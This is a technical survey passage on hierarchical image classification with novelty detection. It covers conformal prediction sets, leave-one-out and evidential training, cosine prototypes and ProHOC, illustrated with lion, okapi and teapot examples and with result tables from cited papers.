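Conformal prediction is a method for turning a classifier's scores into a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. In its common form, the designer computes 1 minus the probability of the true class for each calibration photograph. If the target is 95%, the cut-off is roughly the 95th percentile of these values. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new photograph includes every class with a probability of at least 0.3. For example, if the classifier gives a blurred photograph of a lion a probability of 0.50 for lion and 0.42 for panda, the set is {lion, panda}.

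Such a set can be a scattered list, so several groups have restricted it to nodes of a hierarchy. Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity*, propose two versions. One returns a single node on the path from the most probable leaf to the root. The other returns a combination of up to r nodes. The table gives the average number of classes in the set at a 90% target, which all the versions met:

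| Dataset | Classes | Classifier's accuracy | One node | Up to three nodes | Any set of classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 97 | 90% | 4.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Caltech-256 (objects) | 256 | 76% | 44.7 | 20.3 | 3.6 |
| PlantCLEF 2015 (plants) | 1,000 | 42% | 520.9 | 389.7 | 44.1 |

On the plant dataset, the single-node answer covered more than half of all species on average. The hierarchy has only families, genera and species, so when the likely candidates are species from different families, the only node that contains them all is the root. Mortier and colleagues show this with a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, a species in the training data. The single-node version returned the root, while a three-node answer consisted of the correct species and two that look similar.

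In *Hierarchical Conformal Classification*, den Hengst, Blin and colleagues (2025) let the number of returned nodes vary with the input. They first list groups of nodes, where the nodes in each group cover every leaf exactly once. The example tree has five such groups: all the leaves; animal, car and truck; panda, lion, zebra and vehicle; animal and vehicle; and the root alone. Each group gets its own conformal predictor, and the method returns the set that best balances having few nodes against having few leaves beneath them.

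Choosing the most convenient of several sets after seeing them weakens the guarantee, so all the predictors use the same stricter cut-off. On ImageNet with a 98% target, sets contained the true class 98.8% of the time with this correction and 93.2% without it. The sets averaged 3.7 nodes, fewer than the 11 separate classes in sets from ordinary conformal prediction, but those nodes covered 86 leaves.

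Another option is to treat each level of the tree as a separate problem. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026), on identifying a computer's operating system from its network traffic, describes both this approach and one that builds a prediction set at the leaves and projects it upwards. Projection prevents the contradictions that can arise between separate sets, such as "animal" at the upper level with both "zebra" and "truck" at the lower one.

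### Why the guarantees stop at known classes

The guarantees of Climbing and conformal prediction require exchangeability, meaning that the new photograph and the calibration photographs were equally likely to come in any order. The new photograph is then equally likely to take any rank among them, so it has a 95% chance of falling below a cut-off set at 95%. A photograph of an okapi doesn't come from the same source as the calibration photographs, so the guarantees don't cover it.

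The okapi's leaf probabilities are 0.14 for panda, 0.19 for lion and 0.62 for zebra, so with the conformal cut-off of 0.7 its prediction set is {zebra}. The method is working as designed when it gives the blurred lion two labels, whose closest common ancestor is "animal", and the okapi one confident wrong label.

Overall accuracy may not reveal the problem either. If 1% of inputs are novel and the classifier is right for 95% of known ones, it is right for at least 94% of all inputs even if it mislabels every novel one. More generally, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that the chance that a conformal prediction set contains the true label can fall below its target by as much as the probability of a new label. In one example, half of the new inputs have an unseen label, so sets with a 90% target contain the true label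 at most 50% of the time.

Deng and colleagues tested their classifier on unseen classes. They removed three dog breeds, ambulances and race cars from a small version of ImageNet and plotted accuracy on these classes against the accuracy target, which covered only known classes. They report that the classifier often chose a correct internal node. However, the root also counts as correct in this test, so accuracy on unseen classes can rise just because the classifier gives vaguer answers.

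Lee and colleagues later adapted DARTS to hierarchical novelty detection, where the only correct label for a novel input is its closest known ancestor. The area under the curve of known-class and novel-class accuracy was 8.8% for DARTS and 14.0% for their best method on ImageNet, and 35.1% and 46.8% on the mammal dataset. Hedging therefore places some novel inputs correctly even though it wasn't designed to, but methods built for the task do better.

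These results also show why "animal" from a cautious classifier should not be read as "a new animal". In the experiment with 1,000 classes, DARTS gave 72% of known images an answer above the leaves, and all of those answers would have been false if read as claims of novelty. The trefoil got the root, which is the correct answer for a teapot. A cautious classifier gives a coarse label when it can't determine which known class is right, not when it has ruled them all out. A system that needs to report both uncertainty and novelty should give the node and a separate novelty score, such as distance in feature space.

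Xie and colleagues add an explicit claim of this kind to conformal prediction. Their sets can include a "joker", a symbol for all labels that have not yet appeared. To decide whether to include it, they test the hypothesis that the input has a new label. The simplest version of the test uses only the number n of labelled examples and the number M₁ of classes that appear exactly once among them:

p = (M₁ + 1)/(n + 1).

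The value of p is higher when many classes have a single example, because this suggests that more classes are still to come. With 10,000 animal sightings and 40 species seen only once, p is 0.4%. If p is small enough, the method leaves out the joker, the label that stands for any unseen class. Other versions of the test also use the input's features.

This guarantee covers new classes, but only if they arise in the same way as the classes in the data. A survey that records every animal passing a camera may meet that condition, but a training set with 1,000 photographs each of pandas, lions, zebras, cars and trucks does not, because someone chose the five classes in advance. No class in that set appears exactly once, so p is 0.02%, however common okapis are where the classifier is used. The joker also has no position in the tree, because the method treats labels as unrelated names. Even when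 the method correctly marks an okapi as new, it can't identify it as an animal.

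## Adding a novel class under each parent

A top-down classifier makes a chain of decisions, so a mistake near the root makes every decision below it wrong. The flattened method makes a single decision instead. It adds a novel class under each internal node, to stand for everything new that belongs directly there, and puts the known and novel classes in one list. On the example tree, the list has eight entries: panda, lion, zebra, car, truck, "novel animal", "novel vehicle" and "novel at the root". A single softmax gives each entry a probability, and the classifier picks the most probable one. If it picks "novel animal", the answer is the node animal.

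The tree now matters only for how the probabilities add up. The probability of a broader class is the sum over its children, with the novel class counted as one of them:

P(animal) = P(panda) + P(lion) + P(zebra) + P(novel animal).

A flattened classifier has only one step, so errors can't accumulate. The truck with a lion painted on its side doesn't have to be classified as a vehicle rather than an animal before it can be classified as a truck. A flattened classifier also needs less tuning, because it has only one bias on its novel classes, while a top-down method may need a separate threshold at each internal node.

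Three of the eight classes have no photographs. A network trained only on the five leaves learns to give the other three almost no probability, whatever the input. The designer therefore has to use photographs of known classes as substitutes, although Wallin and colleagues warn that these may represent real novelties poorly.

### Relabelling some of the lions

The simplest substitute is a known photograph with a more general label. Lee and colleagues move each training photograph's label up to its parent with probability r, then up again with the same probability, and so on towards the root. With r at 25%, 100 photographs of lions become about 75 examples of "lion", 19 of "novel animal" and 6 of "novel at the root". Training then proceeds as for an ordinary eight-class classifier.

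For a photograph of an animal, let q be one leaf's share of the animal probability. If such a classifier matched these proportions perfectly, it would give that leaf a probability proportional to q(1 − r) and "novel animal" a probability proportional to r(1 − r). "Novel animal" would therefore have the highest probability only if every leaf's share were below r. This is the same test as a threshold of r on the top softmax probability at the animal node.

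In the hierarchical softmax outputs used earlier, the okapi's largest share was 0.65, for zebra. With r at 25%, the classifier would label it a zebra. Raising r above 65% doesn't help, because above 50% "novel at the root" becomes more probable than "novel animal" for every photograph. Adding a bias between 0.96 and 1.35 to the logits of the novel classes moves the okapi to "novel animal" and leaves the lion at its leaf, but the teapot goes to "novel vehicle" instead of the root.

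A real network only approximates these proportions, so the best rate has to come from experiment. Lee and colleagues tried rates from 5% to 95% and settled on 30% for ImageNet, 25% for the mammals of AwA2 and 15% for the birds of CUB. They also noted that each time a lion carries the label "novel animal", training penalizes the network for correctly answering "lion".

### Deleting the lion from the tree

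Their leave-one-out method avoids that penalty by changing the tree instead of the label. A photograph of a lion goes through three stages:

1. With the tree intact, the correct answer is "lion", and the alternatives are panda, zebra, car and truck.
2. With lion deleted, the correct answer is "novel animal", and the alternatives are panda, zebra, car and truck.
3. With animal and everything under it deleted, the correct answer is "novel at the root", and the alternatives are car and truck.

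Let S(k) be the exponential of the logit for class k, and N(s) the novel class under node s. For a photograph x with label y, the loss is

−log [S(y) / Σ over all leaves l of S(l)]
+ Σₐ −log [S(N(parent of a)) / (S(N(parent of a)) + Σ over remaining leaves l of S(l))].

The outer sum in the second term runs over y and each of its ancestors below the root. The method deletes each of these nodes a in turn, and the remaining leaves are those still in the tree after it deletes a.

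For a photograph of a lion, "lion" and "novel animal" never appear in the same fraction, so raising one doesn't require lowering the other. The novel classes never share a fraction either. Training on the photograph raises both "novel animal" and "novel at the root" relative to the leaves, but no term in the loss compares the two, so which of them scores higher for an okapi depends on how the network generalizes.

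Lee and colleagues got their best results by combining leave-one-out with the top-down method. They train a top-down classifier, then join the outputs of all its nodes into one vector and use it in place of the image features. For the okapi, the vector would be (0.95, 0.05, 0.15, 0.20, 0.65, 0.40, 0.60), made up of the outputs at the root, animal and vehicle. No early decision is final, because the flattened classifier receives the confident output at the root together with the uncertain one at animal.

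### The results of 2018

The table gives the percentage of novel images that each method assigned to the closest known ancestor, with the bias set so that known accuracy is 50%. DARTS, the rule that trades specificity for accuracy, is the baseline.

| Method | ImageNet | AwA2 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, adapted | 10.9 | 36.8 | 40.4 |
| Relabelling | 15.3 | 45.7 | 38.2 |
| Leave-one-out | 15.7 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
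| Top-down outputs with leave-one-out | 18.8 | 53.6 | 43.3 |

Later work started from these figures. The combined method beats DARTS by a wide margin on ImageNet and AwA2, but by only three points on CUB. It still puts four of five novel ImageNet images at the wrong node. Lee and colleagues found that most wrong predictions were close to the correct node, so some of these errors are small.

The combination doesn't always help. Lee and colleagues also tested on CIFAR-100, whose tree has just 20 groups of five classes. They kept two classes in each group as known and treated the other three as novel. Leave-one-out alone scored 23.7%, the combined method 22.8% and DARTS 22.4%. They suggest that the tree is too simple for the top-down outputs to add much information.

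*Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation* compares leave-one-out with the top-down method alone on CUB. The top-down method placed 25% of novel birds correctly with 46% accuracy on known classes, while leave-one-out placed 42% correctly with 50% accuracy on known classes. Better novelty scores raised the top-down method's 25% to at most 31%.

The thresholds probably explain part of the gap, since the researchers tuned them on classes from other branches. They can't explain all of it, because a version without thresholds still placed only 26% of novel birds correctly. In that version, each node had an extra "novel" output trained on classes from outside the node. Like the other top-down versions, it accumulated errors and trained on examples that bore little resemblance to the novel classes.

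### Prototypes for traffic signs

Relabelling gives every internal node some photographs, so a network can also learn what a typical member of each node looks like. *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Ruiz and Serrat, 2022) learns a prototype, which is a direction in feature space, for each leaf and internal node. The classifier picks the node whose prototype has the smallest angle to the image's features. If the network was trained on signs for 20 and 50 km/h limits but not 30, the closest prototype to a 30 km/h sign should be "speed limit".

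The main part of the training loss is a softmax over cosines:

−log [exp(s · cos θ_y) / Σⱼ exp(s · cos θⱼ)],

where θⱼ is the angle between the image's features and prototype j, y is the image's label, which may be a relabelled one, and s is a fixed scale. Three further terms arrange the space. One keeps images closer to their own prototype than to any other. The other two use the tree, and require images and prototypes to be closest to the classes that are fewest edges away. On the example tree, panda is two edges from lion and car is four. If a photograph of a lion had a cosine of 0.3 with the panda prototype and 0.4 with the car prototype, the penalty would be 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1.

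Ruiz and Serrat tested on two collections of signs. Tsinghua-Tencent 100K has 80 known and 23 novel types in a shallow tree, and the Mapillary set has about twice as many types. They ran Lee and colleagues' code on the same image features. The table gives novel accuracy in percent at two levels of known accuracy, averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Tsinghua-Tencent, 50% known | Tsinghua-Tencent, 70% known | Mapillary, 50% known | Mapillary, 70% known |
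|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-down outputs with leave-one-out | 55.8 | 12.6 | 36.4 | 9.5 |
| Relabelling | 52.3 | 48.7 | 30.9 | 24.6 |
| Cosine prototypes | 87.2 | 83.7 | 47.7 | 40.5 |

The prototypes did much better on both sets. At 90% known accuracy, where a driving system would operate, they still placed 75% of novel signs correctly on the first set and 24% on the second. The combined method of Lee and colleagues lost most of its novel accuracy as known accuracy rose from 50% to 70%. Reporting only the result at 50% would hide this drop.

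However, the same code also did badly on the bird dataset, CUB, where it reached 9.9%. Lee and colleagues had reported 43.3%, and Pyakurel and Yu later got 44.4% when they reran the method. Something may therefore have gone wrong in Ruiz and Serrat's run of the combined method, so the comparison with relabelling is more reliable.

The prototypes did slightly worse than relabelling on animals and birds. They placed 36.4% of novel images correctly on AwA2 and 35.7% on CUB, compared with 38.7% and 38.1% for relabelling. Ruiz and Serrat's explanation is that people design traffic signs so that signs with related meanings look alike, whereas carnivores share no obvious visual feature.

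The terms that use the tree contributed little. At 80% known accuracy, removing all three extra terms changed novel accuracy from 80.7% to 80.9% on Tsinghua-Tencent and from 35.8% to 33.7% on Mapillary. Better image features mattered more. Pretraining the backbone on signs, instead of only on ImageNet, raised novel accuracy on Mapillary from 34.3% to 47.7% at 50% known accuracy.

### One lion, two correct answers

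Leave-one-out removes the penalty on "lion", but it uses the same photograph as an example of "lion" at one stage and of "novel animal" at the next. It has no rule for which class should score higher when both are available at test time.

Suppose the logits for a lion are 6 each for "lion", "novel animal" and "novel at the root", and 0 for the other leaves. The loss is 0.025. If the logit for "novel animal" rises to 7, the loss falls to 0.018, although the classifier now labels the lion a novel animal. Pyakurel and Yu point out this conflict in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection via Fine-Grained Evidence Allocation*. They found that the logits for known and novel birds overlapped heavily after leave-one-out training. In one of their examples, the combined method assigned a yellow-bellied flycatcher, a novel species, to the known leaf "Acadian flycatcher" and a real Acadian flycatcher to the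 parent class.

To remedy this, they fix how strong each answer should be. The network outputs an amount of evidence eₖ for each class, as it did at individual nodes earlier, but here a single list covers all leaves and novel classes. The evidence defines a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. Its parameters are αₖ = eₖ + 1, and the predicted probability of class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the parameters. More evidence concentrates the distribution more tightly around that prediction.

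Training keeps the three stages of leave-one-out but gives the parameters target values. The target is β₁ for the correct leaf, a smaller value β₂ for the correct novel classes, and 1, meaning no evidence, for the wrong leaves. The settings for CUB were 65 and 20. A photograph of a lion would then have these targets:

| Output | Target |
|---|---|
| lion | 65 |
| novel animal | 20 |
| novel at the root | 20 |
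| panda, zebra, car, truck | 1 |
| novel vehicle | none |

At each stage, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's Dirichlet distribution and the target distribution, over the classes available at that stage. Evidence above 20 for "novel animal" now increases the loss, so the lion's leaf should win by 45.

Pyakurel and Yu state two theorems about this loss. The first, about the margin, is that when the wrong leaves' parameters are at 1, the loss falls as the correct leaf's parameter rises to β₁ and grows beyond it. The same holds for the novel classes at β₂. The second is that the training stages don't push the same output in opposite directions, but its proof wrongly treats the trigamma function, which appears in the slope of the loss, as negative. The function is positive for every positive number, so conflicts between the stages remain possible during training.

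The end point does not depend on that proof. The divergence is zero only when two distributions are equal, and the targets agree wherever the stages share a class, so a single set of outputs can match the targets at every stage.

Both theorems concern training photographs of known classes, so they don't guarantee the hoped-for result that an okapi's evidence for zebra drops below its evidence for "novel animal". The bird tests give some support for this hope, since novel birds received clearly less evidence than known ones. However, "novel animal" and "novel at the root" have the same target for every animal, so the margin separates known from novel but doesn't help choose the right parent.

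### How much the margin helps

Pyakurel and Yu ran both kinds of training themselves, with and without the top-down outputs as features. The table gives novel accuracy in percent at 50% known accuracy. Tiny ImageNet is the reduced version with 150 known classes.

| Dataset | Leave-one-out | Evidential | Leave-one-out, top-down features | Evidential, top-down features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 42.3 | 46.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 |
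| AwA2 | 47.8 | 48.2 | 50.3 | 52.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 18.9 | 21.4 | 19.4 | 21.8 |
| ImageNet | 14.9 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 19.3 |
| Mapillary signs | 41.5 | 45.1 | 42.4 | 47.7 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and ten runs with different random seeds on four of the datasets confirmed that the gains were not due to chance. They are less clear when results are compared across papers, because the 52.5% on AwA2 is slightly below the 53.6% that Lee and colleagues originally reported for their combined method.

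On Mapillary signs, Pyakurel and Yu's evidential method scores 47.7%, the same as Ruiz and Serrat's original result for the cosine method. Pyakurel and Yu's rerun of the cosine method reached only 34.2%, so the evidential method is 13.5 points ahead in their table but level with the original result. On Tsinghua-Tencent, they report 71.6% for their method and acknowledge that the prototypes do better.

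The improvement seems to come more from the margin than from the use of evidence. Three standard evidential losses, which have no upper limit on the evidence for the correct class, gave novel accuracies of 13%, 35% and 37% on CUB, all below plain leave-one-out. Setting β₁ below β₂ also hurt, as did making β₁ much larger than β₂, because the known classes then dominate the loss. A wide range of values in between worked about equally well.

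Low evidence for every class could also mark the teapot as foreign. "Novel at the root" trains only on animals and vehicles, so it has not learned to respond to kitchenware. When Pyakurel and Yu gave small photographs of everyday objects and animals to the bird classifier, it produced much less evidence than for known birds. They showed the two distributions but did not report how often a threshold would separate them.

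### Base rates and the ceiling

The 1 in αₖ = eₖ + 1 is a default that can carry prior knowledge. The general form is

αₖ = eₖ + W · aₖ,

where the base rate aₖ is the prior probability of class k and W is the weight of the prior. With K classes, the usual choice is aₖ = 1/K and W = K, which adds 1 to each. Someone who believes that the animal branch is missing many species can give "novel animal" a higher base rate.

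On the example tree, W is 8. Suppose an okapi produces evidence of 6 for "zebra" and 5 for "novel animal". With equal base rates, the parameters are 7 and 6, and the classifier predicts "zebra". If "novel animal" has a base rate of 0.3 and the other seven classes have 0.1 each, the parameters are 6.8 and 7.4, and the prediction changes to "animal". A clear lion with evidence of 64 for its leaf and 19 for "novel animal" is still classified as a lion. The prior has the most effect when evidence is weak, whereas a bias on a logit multiplies the odds by the same factor for every input.

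The method still requires choosing base rates for the novel classes, which is as hard as choosing a threshold when there are no novel examples. In their experiments, Pyakurel and Yu raised the total base rate of the novel classes from 0 to 1 and divided it evenly among them. They did not test whether using a different base rate for each branch improves the results.

Novel accuracy rose with the base rate until it peaked at about 57% on CUB, 58% on AwA2, 72% on the traffic signs and 22% on Tiny ImageNet, while known accuracy eventually fell to zero. At that extreme, the classifier rarely picks a known class, so most of the remaining errors on novel classes must come from choosing the wrong parent. The peak on Tiny ImageNet is almost the same as the 21.8% in the table, so giving up the known classes entirely would barely improve novel accuracy. Pyakurel and Yu attribute this low peak to the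 depth of the tree, which has 12 levels and 86 internal nodes.

Training can address the choice of parent directly. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adapts leave-one-out to a system that finds objects in street and household scenes and assigns unknown ones to groups such as animal or furniture. It describes each group by a region in feature space, built from the group's known members and widened by a learned amount. When the method hides the giraffe class, it also removes giraffes from the animal region, so a giraffe photograph has to fit a region built from the other animals. Training then compares how well the photograph fits each group, which Lee and colleagues' loss does not do.

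Hiding only giraffe imitates a new object whose group is known, while hiding all animals imitates one whose group is missing. Zhang and colleagues also estimate from the known classes how often each case should occur, and weight the losses for the stages accordingly.

The test used 80 classes in 12 groups, with 20, 40 and then 60 classes known. It covered only unknown objects that the system had already found and flagged as such, so it measured only how well the system chose the parent. The table gives the percentage of these objects assigned to the correct node.

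| Method | 20 known classes | 40 known classes | 60 known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' flattened method | 56 | 37 | 33 |
| Top-down method from *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* | 65 | 35 | 45 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 65 | 37 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues, without hiding classes | 48 | 30 | 44 |

With 20 known classes, the root was the correct answer for 54% of unknown objects, which makes the first column easier. With 60 known classes, the root was never correct, and the top-down method beat the older flattened one by 12 points. Flattening's advantage on CUB therefore doesn't hold for every tree and task. Hiding classes during training improved Zhang and colleagues' results in all three settings. When no classes were hidden, a group appeared in training only as a wrong answer, and with 20 known classes the system chose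 the root for 99.5% of the objects that belonged to a group.

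## One probability distribution over the whole hierarchy

The flattened method has to train "novel animal" on photographs of known animals. ProHOC (probabilistic hierarchical OOD classification), a 2025 method by Wallin and colleagues, avoids this by training ordinary classifiers on only the known classes. It uses a formula to estimate how likely an input is to be new at each node. The output is a single distribution over the same eight answers, which are the five leaves and the three novel classes.

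### A novel child at every node

ProHOC treats each novel class as an extra child of its node. The probability of any answer is the product of the steps that lead to it:

P(lion) = P(animal) × P(lion | animal)
P(novel animal) = P(animal) × P(novel here | animal).

In general, for an input x and an answer c,

P(c | x) = Π P(c′ | parent of c′, x),

where c′ runs over c and all its ancestors below the root. This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds exactly if every input belongs to one and only one of the eight answers. It needs no further assumption about independence, because a lion is always an animal.

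The hierarchical softmax classifier in *Fine-grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification* also multiplies probabilities along the path, but it has no novel classes, so it needs a separate stopping rule. ProHOC gives "novel animal" a probability that can be compared directly with those of the leaves.

The chain rule doesn't supply the conditional probabilities, though, and the training photographs contain no examples from which a network could learn P(novel here | animal).

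### One network for each depth

To estimate that probability, Wallin and colleagues want a classifier that gives an okapi a high probability of being an animal without strongly favoring any particular animal. They train a separate network for each depth of the tree. In the example tree, one network distinguishes animals from vehicles, and another distinguishes all five leaves. Both are trained on the same photographs with different labels, so a photograph of a lion is labeled "animal" for the first network and "lion" for the second. If a leaf lies higher in the tree than the others, it keeps its own label in all the deeper networks.

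Networks at different depths are meant to learn different features. The animal-or-vehicle network can rely on fur, legs and eyes, which an okapi also has. The leaf network needs manes, stripes and black eye patches, which an okapi has in an unfamiliar combination.

An alternative is to train only the leaf network and add up the probabilities of the leaves under each node. Wallin and colleagues compared the two approaches on novel images. They took the depth of each image's correct node as given and checked how often each approach picked the right node at that depth.

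| Dataset | Network for that depth | Summed leaf probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| FGVC-Aircraft | 67.3% | 50.3% |
| iNaturalist19 | 76.5% | 73.6% |
| SimpleHierImageNet | 70.1% | 68.5% |

The separate networks were much better on aircraft, but only two or three points better on the other datasets. This may be because airliners from different manufacturers can look very alike. A leaf network may then match an unfamiliar Boeing to an Airbus variant of similar shape, while a network trained to classify aircraft by manufacturer has had to learn how their aircraft differ.

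The extra networks add considerable computation. SimpleHierImageNet has 11 levels, so ProHOC trains 11 ResNet-50 networks, with between 2 and 518 classes, and runs every test image through all of them. Wallin and colleagues also tested a version that needs less computation, in which one frozen DINOv2 network computes the image features and a small classifier for each depth uses them.

### Working out the probability of "novel here"

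Suppose the leaf network gives the okapi these probabilities:

| panda | lion | zebra | car | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The simplest version of ProHOC uses the outside probability, which is the total probability the network assigns to classes outside the node. At animal, this is the 0.15 for car and truck. If the animal-or-vehicle network classifies the picture as an animal with certainty, the 0.15 can't indicate a vehicle, so ProHOC treats it as evidence that the animal belongs to a new class. "Novel animal" then gets 0.15 and panda gets 0.40, so panda is the most probable answer.

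Wallin and colleagues found that this version gives novel classes too little probability, because it ignores the network's uncertainty among the children themselves. Their main version adds the entropy of the children. Let p_y be the probability the network gives to child y of node c, and let q_y be the same probability after rescaling, so that the children's probabilities sum to 1. Then

outside(c) = 1 − Σ p_y
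H(c) = −Σ q_y log q_y
s(c) = H(c) + outside(c)
P(novel here | c) = s(c) / (s(c) + Σ p_y)
P(y | c) = p_y / (s(c) + Σ p_y).

For the okapi, the rescaled probabilities are 0.47, 0.29 and 0.24, and their entropy is 1.06 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Adding the outside probability of 0.15 gives a score s of 1.21. The three children's original probabilities sum to 0.85, so the total including s is 2.06. Dividing by this total gives a probability of about 0.59 for "novel animal" and lowers panda to 0.19, lion to 0.12 and zebra to 0.10.

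This formula is a design choice. Entropy isn't a probability, and no theorem requires one unit of it to count as much as an outside probability of 1. Wallin and colleagues call the scores hand-crafted and justify the sum by arguing that its two parts capture different kinds of uncertainty. The base of the logarithm also affects the result, and with entropy in bits, "novel animal" would get 0.66.

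The probability of "novel here" also depends on the number of children, because entropy has a higher maximum at nodes with more children. If the network splits its probability evenly among a node's children and puts none outside them, "novel here" gets 0.41 with two children, 0.52 with three and 0.82 with a hundred.

Wallin and colleagues compared five scores on aircraft by testing each internal node as a separate detector. The table's first two columns show the scores applied to the okapi, and the others show the aircraft results, averaged over nodes.

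| Score for "novel here" | Okapi: novel animal | Okapi: panda | F1 | Novel inputs caught | Known inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside probability | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 42% | 9% |
| 1 minus the highest child probability | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 45% | 10% |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 45% | 12% |
| Entropy plus outside probability | 0.59 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 52% | 15% |
| Outside logits | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 14% | 1% |

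The last score adds the logits of the outside classes before applying the softmax. Adding logits multiplies their exponentials, so if the logits are the logarithms of the probabilities, car and truck contribute 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 instead of 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. This explains why the score detects so few novel inputs.

Entropy plus outside probability has the best F1, but it also flags the most known inputs. Some of its advantage may therefore come from flagging more inputs overall rather than from better separating known inputs from novel ones. Wallin and colleagues say that many of the flagged known inputs would otherwise have gone to the wrong child. If those inputs are counted as correctly flagged, the combination's F1 is 0.59, compared with 0.55 for entropy alone and 0.49 for outside probability alone.

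### Choosing the answer with the smallest expected distance

ProHOC doesn't simply pick the most probable answer. It computes, for each node, the average number of edges to the correct node under its own distribution, and picks the node with the smallest average:

f(x) = the c that minimises Σ dist(c, c′) · P(c′ | x),

where the sum runs over all the answers c′, and "novel animal" sits at the node animal when counting edges.

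This example assumes that the animal-or-vehicle network gives the okapi 0.95 for animal, and it leaves out "novel at the root" for now. The table shows the main candidates under both versions of the formula.

| Answer | Outside probability only: probability | Expected distance | With entropy: probability | Expected distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| panda | 0.38 | 1.16 | 0.18 | 1.13 |
| lion | 0.24 | 1.44 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
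| animal | 0.14 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With outside probability only, panda is the most probable answer, but animal has the smallest expected distance. Animal is one edge from panda, lion and zebra, which are two edges from each other. So in this example, the decision rule alone is enough to classify the okapi correctly.

ProHOC's rule is equivalent to starting at the root and moving down to a child for as long as one child's branch, including any novel classes in it, has more than half of the total probability. Moving the prediction from a node to one of its children brings it one edge closer to the correct answer if that answer lies at or below the child, and takes it one edge further away otherwise. The move therefore reduces the expected distance only if the child's branch has more than half of the probability.

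Wallin and colleagues tested how much this rule contributes. The table gives the average of known and novel accuracy.

| Dataset | Outside probability, most probable | Outside probability, smallest distance | With entropy, most probable | With entropy, smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleHierImageNet | 39.7% | 43.5% | 45.8% | 46.4% |
| iNaturalist19 | 38.4% | 42.0% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
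| FGVC-Aircraft | 47.4% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 50.3% |

The rule shortened the mean distance in all six comparisons, as intended, and also improved accuracy, which it isn't designed to do. Accuracy gains were largest for the version without entropy. Both entropy and the distance rule make the classifier stop earlier when several siblings are plausible, so each adds less when the other is already in use.

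### What the method gains and what it costs

The next table gives the main results with ResNet-50 networks. Accuracy is an average over classes, and distance is the balanced mean hierarchical distance for an equal mix of known and novel classes. The depth oracle is a hypothetical classifier that is given the depth of the correct answer and uses the network for that depth.

| Dataset | Measure | Hierarchical softmax classifier | ProHOC, outside probability | ProHOC, with entropy | Depth oracle |
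|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleHierImageNet | known accuracy | 76.8% | 67.8% | 62.5% | 79.7% |
| | novel accuracy | 7.8% | 19.2% | 30.3% | 72.5% |
| | distance | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.21 | 0.93 |
| iNaturalist19 | known accuracy | 68.1% | 66.1% | 57.7% | 72.4% |
| | novel accuracy | 8.4% | 18.0% | 35.6% | 75.9% |
| | distance | 1.28 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| FGVC-Aircraft | known accuracy | 77.9% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 84.7% |
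| | novel accuracy | 14.4% | 17.1% | 22.7% | 67.6% |
| | distance | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.58 |

On iNaturalist19, ProHOC with entropy placed 35.6% of novel images at the right node, compared with 8.4% for the hierarchical softmax classifier. But ProHOC's accuracy on known classes was 57.7%, compared with 72.4% for an ordinary classifier that always predicts a leaf.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how common novel inputs are. If 1% of 10,000 wildlife photographs were novel, then at these accuracies ProHOC would place about 36 of the 100 novel images correctly, but it would assign the correct leaf to about 1,450 fewer known images than the ordinary classifier. ProHOC gets more answers exactly right than the ordinary classifier only if at least 29% of the inputs are novel.

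ProHOC compares better with the ordinary classifier when errors are measured by distance in the hierarchy, because most of the known images it gets wrong stop at an ancestor of the correct leaf, which is a true but vague answer. On iNaturalist19, the mean distance for known images fell from 0.85 with the ordinary classifier to 0.78 with ProHOC, because a vague answer often replaced a wrong species. On SimpleHierImageNet it rose from 0.82 to 0.96, so ProHOC did worse on known classes by both measures there.

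Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing the right depth. Given the correct depth, the oracle finds the right node for 68% to 76% of novel classes, more than twice ProHOC's accuracy on every dataset. The networks often identify the broad category of an image, but ProHOC then goes too deep or stops too early. In all three datasets, it placed many novel images exactly one node too deep.

A method can do better than the oracle on distance, although Wallin and colleagues treat the oracle as an upper bound on performance. This is possible because the oracle has to assign every known image to a leaf, even when the prediction is uncertain. On aircraft, the oracle's mean distance for known images was 0.49, while ProHOC's was 0.41.

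Better image features from DINOv2 helped on two of the three datasets. On iNaturalist19, novel accuracy rose to 49.6% and known accuracy to 60.1%. On SimpleHierImageNet, known accuracy rose by 19 points and novel accuracy by 4. As before, DINOv2 had already been trained on images of the hidden classes.

### Sending teapots to the root

Every known class lies under the root, so the root's outside probability is always zero and it needs a separate score. Wallin and colleagues allow any positive score from a yes-or-no detector as s(root), and they chose the entropy of the leaf network's distribution over all the leaves.

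The teapot from the first example has leaf probabilities of 0.15, 0.05, 0.05, 0.55 and 0.20. Their entropy is 1.23, so "novel at the root" gets a probability of 1.23/(1.23 + 1), or 0.55. That is more than half, so the answer is the root.

On aircraft, this approach sent 78%, 84% and 94% of the images from three unrelated datasets to the root. The average of known and novel accuracy within the hierarchy fell from 50.3% to 47.1%.

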